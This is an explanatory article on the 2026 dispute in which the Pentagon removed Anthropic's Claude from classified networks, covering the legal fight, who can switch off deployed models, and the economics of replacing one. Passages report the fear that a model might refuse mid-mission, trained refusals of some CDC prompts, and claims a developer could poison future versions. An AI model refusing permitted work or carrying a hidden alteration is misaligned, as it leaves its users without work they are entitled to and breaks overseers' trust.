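# Does withdrawing one AI model from government use change what the government can do?

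## How governments came to use commercial AI models, and what withdrawing one means

Governments and armed forces now do some of their work with AI models that private companies build, own and sell mostly to ordinary businesses. The company can stop supplying a model, or the government can stop using it. In 2026 the US Defense Department (also called the Pentagon and, since 2025, the Department of War) began removing Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, from its classified networks because they could not agree on what the military was allowed to do with it. How much such a removal matters depends on what work the model was doing and what replacements were ready.

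### Models, weights and copies

The models in question are large language models, which take in text, often with images or data files attached, and produce text in return, such as an answer, a summary, a plan or a working computer program. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, so models lose the label as newer ones appear. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) similarly uses "frontier" for companies that lead the development of the most advanced models. A near-frontier model is some months behind the frontier models.

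Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights. A cluster of computers adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output comes close to what the developer wants, and after that they stay fixed. To run the model, a computer performs a long series of calculations on the user's text using the weights. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can do this without the developer's help. Most frontier developers therefore keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without further permission.

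A government can get a closed model in two ways. With hosted access, officials send questions to a model running on computers that the developer manages, and the developer can end the access. With an installed copy, the model runs inside a closed network that belongs to the government or one of its contractors. Secret material may not leave such a network, so a model used for classified work has to run inside it. The model also has to pass accreditation, the security review and approval that software needs before it may run on a government network. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to secret.

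### What the military does with them

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the supplier Anthropic, named intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations as uses. When the data-software company Palantir first offered Claude to defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, it described something closer to office work: going through large volumes of data, finding patterns and trends, and reviewing and preparing documents. The two descriptions are compatible, since much intelligence analysis consists of reading more reports than any staff has time for.

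AI models are also used to write software, including outside the government's own networks. In March 2026, government lawyers told a court that the Pentagon's action against Anthropic did not forbid contractors from using Claude under an ordinary commercial licence to write code for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a Wiley Connect round-up by the law firm Wiley Rein. A model withdrawn from the military's computers can therefore still be used to write software that runs on them.

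Accounts of the 2026 dispute often mention the Maven Smart System, a classified Palantir product that combines large amounts of military data for commanders and analysts. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post's sources, reported that Maven, with Claude as a component, produced real-time targeting and ranked targets for the US campaign in Iran. Officers work in Maven, which calls on Claude. Claude was also used in the January 2026 raid against Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*.

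GenAI.mil is a website where Pentagon staff can chat with a model and give it files. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, for a workforce that Google Cloud (2025) put at 3 million civilian and military personnel. It handles only unclassified work. Arroyo (2025) reports in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, suggested using it to write documents and do research. The Pentagon later added versions of xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that this gave users the chance to get a second and third opinion.

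The model is only part of what such a system offers its users. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted an official who pays for Claude at home and said that work taking four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes there. The official blamed the platform, saying that GenAI.mil did not let users connect other software to the models, build agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) or give a model access to an email inbox. These times are one person's unmeasured estimate, but if they are even roughly right, the platform's limits slow that official down more than the choice among leading models would.

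### Four contracts, one classified model

On 14 July 2025 CDAO announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, with no guarantee of the full amount. The office wanted the companies to develop agentic workflows for a range of military tasks. It called its approach "commercial-first", meaning that it would buy products already on the market and adapt them. Even the full $200 million would be only about 1.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which Axios reported as $14 billion.

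By then, federal contractors had already been using Claude since 2024. In November of that year, Palantir announced that Claude was running on its AI Platform in Amazon's cloud. Anthropic supplied the model, Amazon supplied the computing, and Palantir supplied the software and a secure environment accredited at Impact Level 6. Palantir was one of a limited number of companies that the Defense Information Systems Agency had accredited at that level. Anthropic thus reached secret networks through partners that already held an approval it would otherwise have had to seek itself.

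Amodei says that his company, Anthropic, was the first frontier developer on the US government's classified networks. Scientific American repeats this with the qualifier "by public accounts". Axios reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, was still the only one available in the military's classified systems in February 2026, seven months after the Pentagon had signed up four suppliers. This mattered more to the later dispute than Anthropic having been first. The other three suppliers had agreed to drop their safeguards for unclassified military use. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who ran the negotiations with Anthropic, later told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake whichever company made it, because that company might have fallen behind.

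### Three ways a withdrawal comes about

A withdrawal is the end of a government's use of a model, whoever ends it. Sometimes the developer refuses to supply the model, as Anthropic did with companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by doing so. A developer could also refuse to supply a government. The developer would then choose the timing, and the government might not have a replacement ready.

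The customer can also remove the model, perhaps out of anger, over price or because it has found something better. Whatever the reason, it sets the date itself and can keep the old model running while it installs the new one.

Finally, a president, court or legislature can forbid an agency to use a model, against the wishes of both the agency and the seller. In 2026, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, including civilian agencies with no part in the military's dispute. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, carried out the order. On 3 April, after a court had suspended the order, the agency restored Anthropic's models to its own chat service and purchasing catalogue, according to Wiley Connect.

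The Pentagon's case mixes the first two kinds. Anthropic refused a contract term but did not stop the service. Amodei offered to keep the models available, on the company's terms, for as long as the military needed them, and to help move the work to another provider. The government then removed the model, giving itself up to six months to do so. The 2026 episode is therefore evidence about a withdrawal with notice and a cooperative supplier, and a sudden cut-off in the middle of a war could go differently.

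### The dispute of 2026

Like most AI vendors, Anthropic has a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its models, with an addendum for military and intelligence customers. The company was willing to drop every restriction in its Pentagon contract except two. These barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for running fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

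Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that the law already lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a capable model could assemble those scattered records into a picture of any person's life, for the whole population at once. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly that present models are too unreliable. He allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research on their reliability.

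The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the model for "all lawful purposes", without further limits from the developer. A senior official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the company's two exceptions had wide grey areas, and that the military could not work if it had to negotiate individual cases or if Claude unexpectedly blocked an application. Publicly, the department objected on principle, saying in a statement that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (quoted in O'Brien and Toropin (2026), *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Amodei replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, and that as far as the company knew, they had never held up the military's use of Claude. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the limits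 were unworkable, but it does not address the worry about future cases. The main disagreement was over who would decide those cases.

The main events ran as follows.

- Up to February 2026: The Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated for months over putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for "all lawful purposes" and made the same demand of Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic held to its two limits.
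- 15 February: Axios reported that the Pentagon was threatening to cut the company off. An official added that there would have to be an "orderly replacement".
- Late February: Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, or might declare the company a supply-chain risk. He set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on 27 February, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.
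- 26 February: Amodei refused in public.
- 27 February: About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Shortly after it passed, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, as recorded in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He allowed the Pentagon itself up to six months to change over.
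- 3 March: The Pentagon dated two letters to Anthropic, each making the designation under a different statute. The company received them the next day and began its court challenge on 9 March.
- 10 September: Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported.
- October: By this month, on the Pentagon's announced schedule, its classified systems were to run without Claude.

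A supply-chain-risk designation is a legal label that bars a supplier from defence contracts on security grounds. Congress wrote the underlying laws to guard against sabotage, such as an adversary hiding a function in a system. The courts disagreed over whether the label could apply to an American company in a contract dispute. Judge Rita Lin struck the measures down on 27 August but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). A federal appeals court then upheld the bar on military contracts, Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

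### Substitutes, moats and the competing answers

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The contradiction reflected an open question about substitutability, or how fully and how quickly another model can do the work of the one withdrawn. A government has a reason to compel a supplier if nobody else can do the job, but otherwise it may as well let the supplier go.

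Other models may be able to replace a withdrawn one almost fully, but not quickly. A senior official told Axios in February that rival models were "just behind" Claude in specialised government applications, which suggests a nearly full substitute. But in mid-March the head of the Pentagon's digital and AI office, Cameron Stanley, expected it to take over a month before the military could even begin to replace the Anthropic products it was using in its Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The effect of withdrawal also depends on the use. Maven users had only Claude, but people drafting memos with Gemini on GenAI.mil lost no tool they had been using, because Claude's addition to that platform was still under negotiation.

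A technical moat is a lasting technical advantage that rivals cannot copy with ordinary money and time. Anthropic was alone on the classified networks because of an early partnership and an accreditation, both of which other companies could obtain, so its position there was not a moat. A moat would have to be an ability of the model itself that competitors tried for years to train into theirs without success. Michael plainly did not believe any company had one, since he told reporters that the leading company changes every month, maybe every week. If he is right, a developer's refusal does little more than make the customer switch models. A refusal by a developer that did have a moat would leave the customer with a worse tool for as long as the moat lasted.

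People close to the 2026 dispute have given quite different answers on what a withdrawal changes.

- Only the supplier changes: Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, told O'Brien and Toropin that it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single vendor.
- The military loses capability, at least until rivals catch up: Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, said that the designation would hurt its ability to acquire the best technology.
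- The effect runs through rules and through the terms other firms accept: Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and other former officials warned Congress of a dangerous precedent with consequences far beyond this one dispute.
- The effect is perverse, because a less careful supplier takes over: Scientific American lent this some support with its account of OpenAI, which took the classified work within hours on the Pentagon's terms and added limits on surveillance only after pressure on its chief executive, Sam Altman.

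## Who can switch off a model that a government already runs

Whoever manages the computers a model runs on can switch it off. With hosted access, the developer manages them. On the Pentagon's classified networks, the Pentagon and its contractors did, and Anthropic could not access the copy of Claude running there. The company still had some influence over how Claude behaved and which versions came next. Much of the 2026 litigation concerned how dangerous that influence was.

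### What a developer can do

A developer can end hosted access by closing the customer's account, which takes effect at the next query. Only the developer can reopen the account, though a court can order it to. The customer can cut off access just as quickly. On 27 February, the day of the president's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff from using Claude and the General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on its chat service, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

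None of this works on an installed copy, because the questions never leave the closed network. The developer also can no longer see what users do. Anthropic's commercial service has software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes block it. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes for national-security customers, has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

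A contract limits what the customer has agreed to do but doesn't change the software. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons were contractual limits. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing. If the Pentagon had broken it, Claude would have kept working. Anthropic would first have had to find out, perhaps from a contractor or the press, and then end the contract or sue. Its suit over the supply-chain-risk designation gives a rough idea of how long suing might take, since the court took 17 days to issue a preliminary order and five and a half months to reach a final ruling. The two sides could lift a contractual limit much faster by agreeing on new terms.

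A contract could also require the customer to ask permission. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court in April, Anthropic denied ever asking for a role in approving operations and said it had offered contract language disavowing one. Even under Michael's account, a refusal by phone would not have stopped the model, though it would have put an officer in the bad position of deciding during an operation whether to break the contract.

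A developer can train a model to decline certain requests. This tendency is stored in the weights, so a copy on a closed network will have it too, and it takes effect even if the developer doesn't know about the request. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. Anthropic trains Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial version may decline to handle.

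A trained refusal is hard for the customer to undo. Users can reword the request or switch to another model, but to change Claude itself, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, because it cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. The Pentagon then has to test and approve the replacement.

Withholding new versions has no immediate effect on an installed copy. The weights stay fixed, so the copy will summarise a report next year about as well as it does now. But it falls further behind as developers release better models, and its training knowledge becomes outdated, although users can give it newer documents to read. How much this matters depends on the job. A year-old model may still be good enough for sorting reports, but in cyber operations an opponent may have a newer one. The developer can resume updates by delivering its next version, or the customer can buy a model from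 a rival.

Developers also supply engineers. Michael argued in the appeals case that Anthropic could continue to affect its models after delivery, mentioning its security-cleared engineers. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could let those engineers in, and that they would work under the Pentagon's oversight. If Anthropic withdrew them, Claude would keep running, but over time faults would come up that other people could not fix. Anthropic could reverse this by sending the engineers back. Palantir's or Amazon's staff might cover some of the work in the meantime, but a company new to classified work could take a long time to help. The vetting for Anthropic's top-secret clearance took 18 months.

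### The model that stops working in mid-mission

Michael feared losing the model during a fight. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* quotes him asking what would happen if operators were using Claude on a mission and "the model itself learns what you're trying to do… and it stops working". In the memo of 2 March that justified the designation, he argued instead that Anthropic itself could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. Part of his evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

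The court record indicates that Anthropic cannot remotely shut off a model the government already runs. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff could neither log in to a Pentagon system nor push changes to a running model. Lin likewise found it undisputed that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. She relied on declarations from Anthropic's own employees, but the government, which had the systems in its possession, offered no evidence against them. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders might well shut Claude off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted that claim, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

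What Michael described to reporters could happen without Anthropic doing anything. A model with fixed weights does not learn from one day to the next, but it can infer the purpose of a request from what the user has typed and refuse. To guard against this, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude on prompts that imitate real work before approving it. These tests can still miss a refusal that only an unusual request would trigger.

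Two of the three appeals judges worried about Claude's unpredictability at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Gregory Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They were right, but the same was true of the models that were to replace Claude, so removing it would not remove the problem. Anthropic's executives instead saw the unpredictability as the reason for having limits, people familiar with the talks told Defense One.

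By the summer the government was arguing mainly about future versions. Its lawyers said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it, which they called poisoning. Any developer could attempt this, because it controls the training. Lin called the risk hypothetical. She noted that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it, and that it had produced no evidence that the tests were inadequate. The Pentagon also did not claim to have found anything wrong when it audited the Anthropic software it already had.

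The appeals court took the danger more seriously. The majority wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both courts had a point, because the Pentagon can refuse any new version it distrusts, but it is left with an ageing copy if it keeps refusing them.

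The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that backed the government in the appeals case, argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on access to critical technology can create an operational risk whether or not it intends sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

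Anthropic could set conditions by contract and could withhold or alter later versions, but it could not withdraw or alter the copy already in use. The institute is therefore right about dependence over months and years, but the court record does not support the fear that a vendor who objects could cut off the model in the middle of an operation. The institute's argument also applies to every company that sells a closed model. A developer that accepts "all lawful purposes" still trains the next version and could decide not to deliver it. Having a second model ready would protect the Pentagon against that, whatever terms its suppliers had signed.

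The Pentagon's own conduct is evidence too, because it allowed up to six months to remove software it had just declared a security risk. Anthropic argued that nobody would do this with a saboteur's product. That is a good argument against a hidden switch but a weaker one against poisoned updates, since a copy that has passed its tests may be safe when the next version is not. But Michael was also still negotiating to keep Anthropic as a supplier. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

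### Forcing a developer to supply

A government may also want to stop a developer from leaving. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its limits. A defence official told Defense One the next day that Hegseth "will not hesitate" to use the Act. By 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, was threatening only to end the partnership and apply the risk label. Hegseth later chose the label.

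The Act lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. That power would apply most clearly to a developer that refused to sell the military a model it was already selling to others. Anthropic was willing to sell but disagreed with the government over the conditions, and the government's power in that kind of dispute is less certain. The Commerce Department's rules for such orders generally let a supplier turn down a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, since it says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy.

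An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would have been even harder to defend. The same rules generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a retrained Claude did not yet exist. The government could have replied that the Commerce Department may override these exceptions, or that the Act gives the president broader power than the rules do. Because Hegseth never carried out the threat, no court had to decide the question.

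Forcing the company to cooperate would have gained the Pentagon little at first. It already had a working copy of Claude, so an order could have freed it from the two contractual limits but would not have made the model more capable. The Pentagon would have gained more later, from new versions and from engineers to support them, but this is the work that a government would find hardest to force a company to do well. Officials who feared that an unhappy supplier might tamper with its next model would have had more reason to fear this from a supplier working under orders.

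When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during the phase-out. Amodei had already offered that help, so the Pentagon could have had it by accepting his offer.

A supplier can be both a security risk and essential, although Amodei called it contradictory to threaten both measures. A military that depends heavily on one model has the most to lose if the developer withholds the next version, and it could respond either by removing the model or by forcing the developer to keep supplying it. Amodei's objection is much stronger against the claim of sabotage, because an official who believed that Anthropic might poison its models would be unlikely to order it to deliver more of them. Lin likewise took the threat to use the Act as evidence that the government did not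 genuinely fear sabotage.

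## How to estimate what a withdrawal takes away

An AI developer may think it would be better if nobody sold AI to an army, but sell it anyway because it expects another company to do so if it refuses. A government that drops a supplier may also expect another to step in. Whether they are right depends on how good the replacement is, when it arrives and what it costs.

### "If I don't supply it, someone else will"

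The scientist example comes from *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 essay by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). Glover pointed out that if the scientist's excuse were sound, it would cover almost anything. A hired killer could also say that somebody else would take the job, and few people would accept that. But the excuse is hard to refute if, like Glover, you judge actions by their consequences, because an action that really changes nothing has no bad consequences.

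A common answer is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover thought this answer failed, largely for a reason he took from the philosopher David Lyons. A full description of the scientist's choice includes the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if he refused. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the same weapons would be made as if they had refused.

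Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work could instead do useful research that the next applicant might not do. His refusal could also make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, which Glover called a spiral. For example, each person who sells a failing currency gives the next person more reason to sell. But Glover did not think side effects always settle the matter. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might influence many people, but an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do better to take the job. Frontier developers are few and well known, so their position is closer to Russell's.

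In Glover's example, an equally good replacement is ready to take the scientist's job. A real replacement may be worse, arrive later or cost more, and then a refusal does take something away. A worse replacement could be less skilled, and so produce fewer weapons, or less scrupulous. Glover considered a reluctant scientist who takes the job and does as little as he can without being fired. A keen replacement would do more harm than he would. Similarly, a replacement model can be less capable than the one withdrawn, or come from a less careful developer.

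Some people would refuse even if they were certain that refusing would change nothing. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that such people keep their own hands clean in a way that will probably harm others. A developer that refuses on this ground isn't predicting that its refusal will have an effect, so evidence about substitutes can't prove it wrong. That evidence matters to a developer that hopes to prevent something, and to a government that wants to know what it will lose.

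### The leakage formula

Leakage is the share of a withdrawn supply that other suppliers replace. It depends on how strongly sellers and buyers respond to price. The price elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the other suppliers raise their output when the price rises by 1%. The price elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage change in the amount buyers use after the same price rise. It is negative because they use less, and |e_d| is its size without the minus sign.

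Suppose that one supplier removes a small quantity q from a market whose total use is Q. The price then rises by some fraction x until supply and demand match again. The other suppliers add about e_s × Q × x, and buyers give up |e_d| × Q × x. Together these amounts have to fill the gap:

q = (e_s + |e_d|) × Q × x

Solving for x and putting it into the amount that buyers give up gives the result:

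fall in total use = q × |e_d| / (e_s + |e_d|)

The rest of q is leakage, so leakage as a share of q is e_s / (e_s + |e_d|). With e_s = 9 and e_d = −1, leakage is 90% and total use falls by a tenth of q. If the supplier that withdraws had 1% of the market, the price would rise by 0.1%, the other suppliers would sell 0.9% more, and buyers would use 0.1% less. If the other suppliers responded to price only as strongly as buyers do, leakage would be 50%.

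When a large supplier is withdrawn, fewer rivals are left to respond, so for a supplier with market share s, e_s in the formula shrinks to (1 − s) × e_s. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a survey in which Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models in 2025. At that share and with the same elasticities, leakage would be about 84%, although elasticities for small price changes are a poor guide to large ones. If a supplier has the whole market, as Claude did on the Pentagon's classified networks, there are no rivals to make up the loss, so leakage starts at zero.

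Leakage should be high for software because it is cheap to copy. An oil company that wants to replace a rival's barrels has to pump more, often from costlier wells. An AI developer that wants to serve a rival's customers can copy its own model's weights for almost nothing. It needs more chips and electricity, but the next thousand chips do about as much work as the last thousand, so it can sell more at roughly the same price. If a model's weights are open, any company with chips can also run it for those customers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. The number of companies that had run models for OpenRouter's customers grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. These figures count new entrants and don't measure elasticity, so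 the elasticity of 9 in the example is still a guess. It would be much too high during a chip shortage, or on a secret network with a fixed number of approved machines.

The evidence on demand is better. Demirer and colleagues found that when a company running an open-weight model raised its price by 1%, its traffic fell by about 1.1%. Some of that traffic presumably went to other companies running the same model, so demand for AI as a whole must respond less to price. In a student thesis at New York University, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) estimated a price elasticity of −0.78 for broader products, such as all of one developer's flagship models, and −1.10 when he assumed a smaller total market. This uncertainty has little effect on the leakage estimate. If e_s is 9, any e_d between −0.5 and −1.1 gives leakage of 89% to 95%.

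### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that all the models are identical, that sellers will serve anyone who pays, and that buyers can switch immediately, none of which is quite true.

Even copies of the same model differ as products. If they didn't, customers would leave any host that charged more than its competitors, and a host that raised its price by 1% would lose far more than 1.1% of its traffic. Part of the reason is that hosts of the same open-weight model differ in speed, reliability and the amount of text they accept at once (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*).

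Users do not always treat different models as interchangeable. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) noted that Claude 3.7 kept its customers even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much for input text and scored higher on a coding test, 72.9% to 60.4%. He suggested that Claude might have qualities the tests missed, or that coding tools might work better with it.

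This is weaker evidence than it looks that Claude would be hard to replace. A new release shows which model people prefer while all of them are on sale. Their loss in a withdrawal depends on how good their second choice is, and someone who always picks Claude may find the runner-up nearly as good. The gap can also vary by task. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, built its product on OpenAI's models alone. It then tested others and, as Costa recounts, found Gemini best at drafting and OpenAI's o3 best at pre-trial analysis. If Harvey lost Gemini, it would have to draft with the second-best model, but its pre-trial work would be unaffected.

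Buyers also seem to look for a replacement of the same kind, open-weight or closed. Lisk estimated that substitution among models on OpenRouter was about 15 times stronger within each group than between them. His sample ended in February 2026, and buyers seem more willing to switch between the groups since then. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading US developers had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), whereas all closed models together had about 80% in mid-2025. The two figures cover slightly different sets of models. Total use of the four developers' models also kept growing, so much of the change may have come from new work going to open-weight models.

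The assumption that other companies will sell matters most when few can do the job. If every capable developer refused the same contract term, leakage would be zero whatever the elasticities. Glover's point about influence applies here. With 90% leakage, a refusal that persuades one rival of equal size to leave as well doubles the fall in use from 10% of q to 20%, which is still modest. The effect becomes large only when almost no willing sellers remain.

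The formula is also of little use for estimating a single customer's loss. A government agency buys too small a share of the world's AI to move the price, so it can replace a withdrawn model at about the market rate, and the formula gives a loss near zero. The agency's real losses are the work it misses while it switches and any difference in quality afterwards.

### Counting lost time

A simple calculation can include both the time lost during the changeover and the time lost while the substitute is less useful than the old model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model saves 1,000 analysts 10 hours a week each. Their agency withdraws it and takes 26 weeks to change over, during which each analyst saves only 5 hours a week. The agency loses 5 hours × 1,000 analysts × 26 weeks, or 130,000 hours. The substitute then saves each analyst 9 hours a week for 13 weeks before it matches the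 old model. The agency loses another 1 hour × 1,000 analysts × 13 weeks, or 13,000 hours, for a total of 143,000 hours.

The old model would have saved 390,000 hours over those 39 weeks, so the agency loses a little over a third of the benefit. About 91% of the loss comes from the changeover. The table shows what happens to the total when one input changes.

| Change | Total loss (hours) |
|---|---:|
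| None | 143,000 |
| The changeover takes 13 weeks | 78,000 |
| Analysts save nothing during the changeover | 273,000 |
| The old model runs until the substitute is ready | 13,000 |
| The substitute saves 9.5 hours a week | 136,500 |
| The substitute takes 26 weeks to catch up | 156,000 |
| The substitute saves only 5 hours a week | 195,000 |

The most important input is how much help the analysts have during the changeover. With the same models and the same 26 weeks, a sudden cut-off that leaves them without any help takes away 21 times as much as a phase-out in which the old model runs until the substitute is ready.

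The quality of the substitute matters more when the gap is wide or lasts long. Each analyst loses 130 hours to the changeover. With a substitute that saves one hour less per week, an analyst would take 130 weeks, or two and a half years, to lose that much again. If no other model could do the job at all, each analyst would lose all 10 hours a week and reach 130 hours in 13 weeks. A government that can't replace a model therefore mainly needs to know how far behind the model's rivals are, while one with several near-equals to choose from should worry more about its own procedures.

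The assumption that a substitute catches up is also a simplification, because the developer of the withdrawn model will probably have released a better one by then. If the substitute always saves each worker one hour a week less than the best model available, the agency loses 52,000 hours a year for as long as it doesn't use the best model.

Glover argued that a small contribution to a harm counts as its fraction of the whole, even if nobody would notice it. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's bowl of beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, but the villagers are just as hungry. By that reasoning, losing one hour a week counts even though an analyst might not notice it, and the 13,000 hours are a real loss, equal to more than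 six years of one person's work at 40 hours a week.

He made an exception for outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as elections, where a vote that doesn't change the winner has no direct effect. Some intelligence work also has thresholds: a warning is useless an hour after the attack, but a routine report can often wait. A total in hours counts both equally, so it can badly understate the effect of a cut-off during an operation.

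### How fast buyers switch

The technical part of switching can be quick. Fradkin found that new models on OpenRouter reached fairly steady use within a few weeks of release. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and its common interface makes switching models unusually easy. A business that has built its own software around one model has more to change. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) lists some of the obstacles. Each model developer has its own format for letting a model call other software, and information a service has stored about past work is hard to move elsewhere.

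*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) measures one of these costs, the charge for moving a long conversation history from a DeepSeek model to one from Alibaba's Qwen family. For a history of 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), Qwen's first charge was about 26 times what DeepSeek charged to continue the same conversation, because DeepSeek had cached its earlier processing of the text and gave a large discount for reusing it. Without the cache, sending the history to Qwen was 44% cheaper than sending it to DeepSeek again. Qwen also had a cache after the first message, so a customer would pay the high charge only once per conversation. That might discourage a business from switching providers every day, but it is a small obstacle to a government that has decided to leave one.

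Businesses rarely switch providers. In a survey cited by Costa, only 11% of teams had done so in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from a company they already used. But many large firms buy from several developers. In another survey he cites, the share of large firms using or testing three or more model families rose from 68% in mid-2025 to 81% in January 2026. Costa concludes that firms treat the models as complements, each good at different things, though he warns that an investor in Anthropic published the first survey and an investor in OpenAI the second. Individuals also use more than one model. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey with a tech-savvy sample, 82.4% of 170 active users used at least two chat assistants.

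Usage records suggest more reliance on a single model than the surveys do. Demirer and colleagues studied which models firms ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud up to June 2025. In any given month, more than half of the firms used a single model, and most of the others put over 90% of their use into one. The researchers think these other firms were mostly trying out the additional models. Azure had few models from OpenAI's closed-model rivals at the time, so a firm that also used Claude through Amazon would have looked less diversified than it was. The records and the surveys can still both be right, since a firm can hold contracts with three developers and send nearly all its work to one.

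A firm that already has a contract with a second developer saves some of the time spent negotiating, but it still has to adapt its software, and its staff still have to learn what the other model does badly. JPMorgan dealt with part of this in advance by building a portal for more than 200,000 employees that can switch between outside models. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had four contracts but couldn't choose between models on its classified networks.

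## How the Pentagon replaced Claude in 2026

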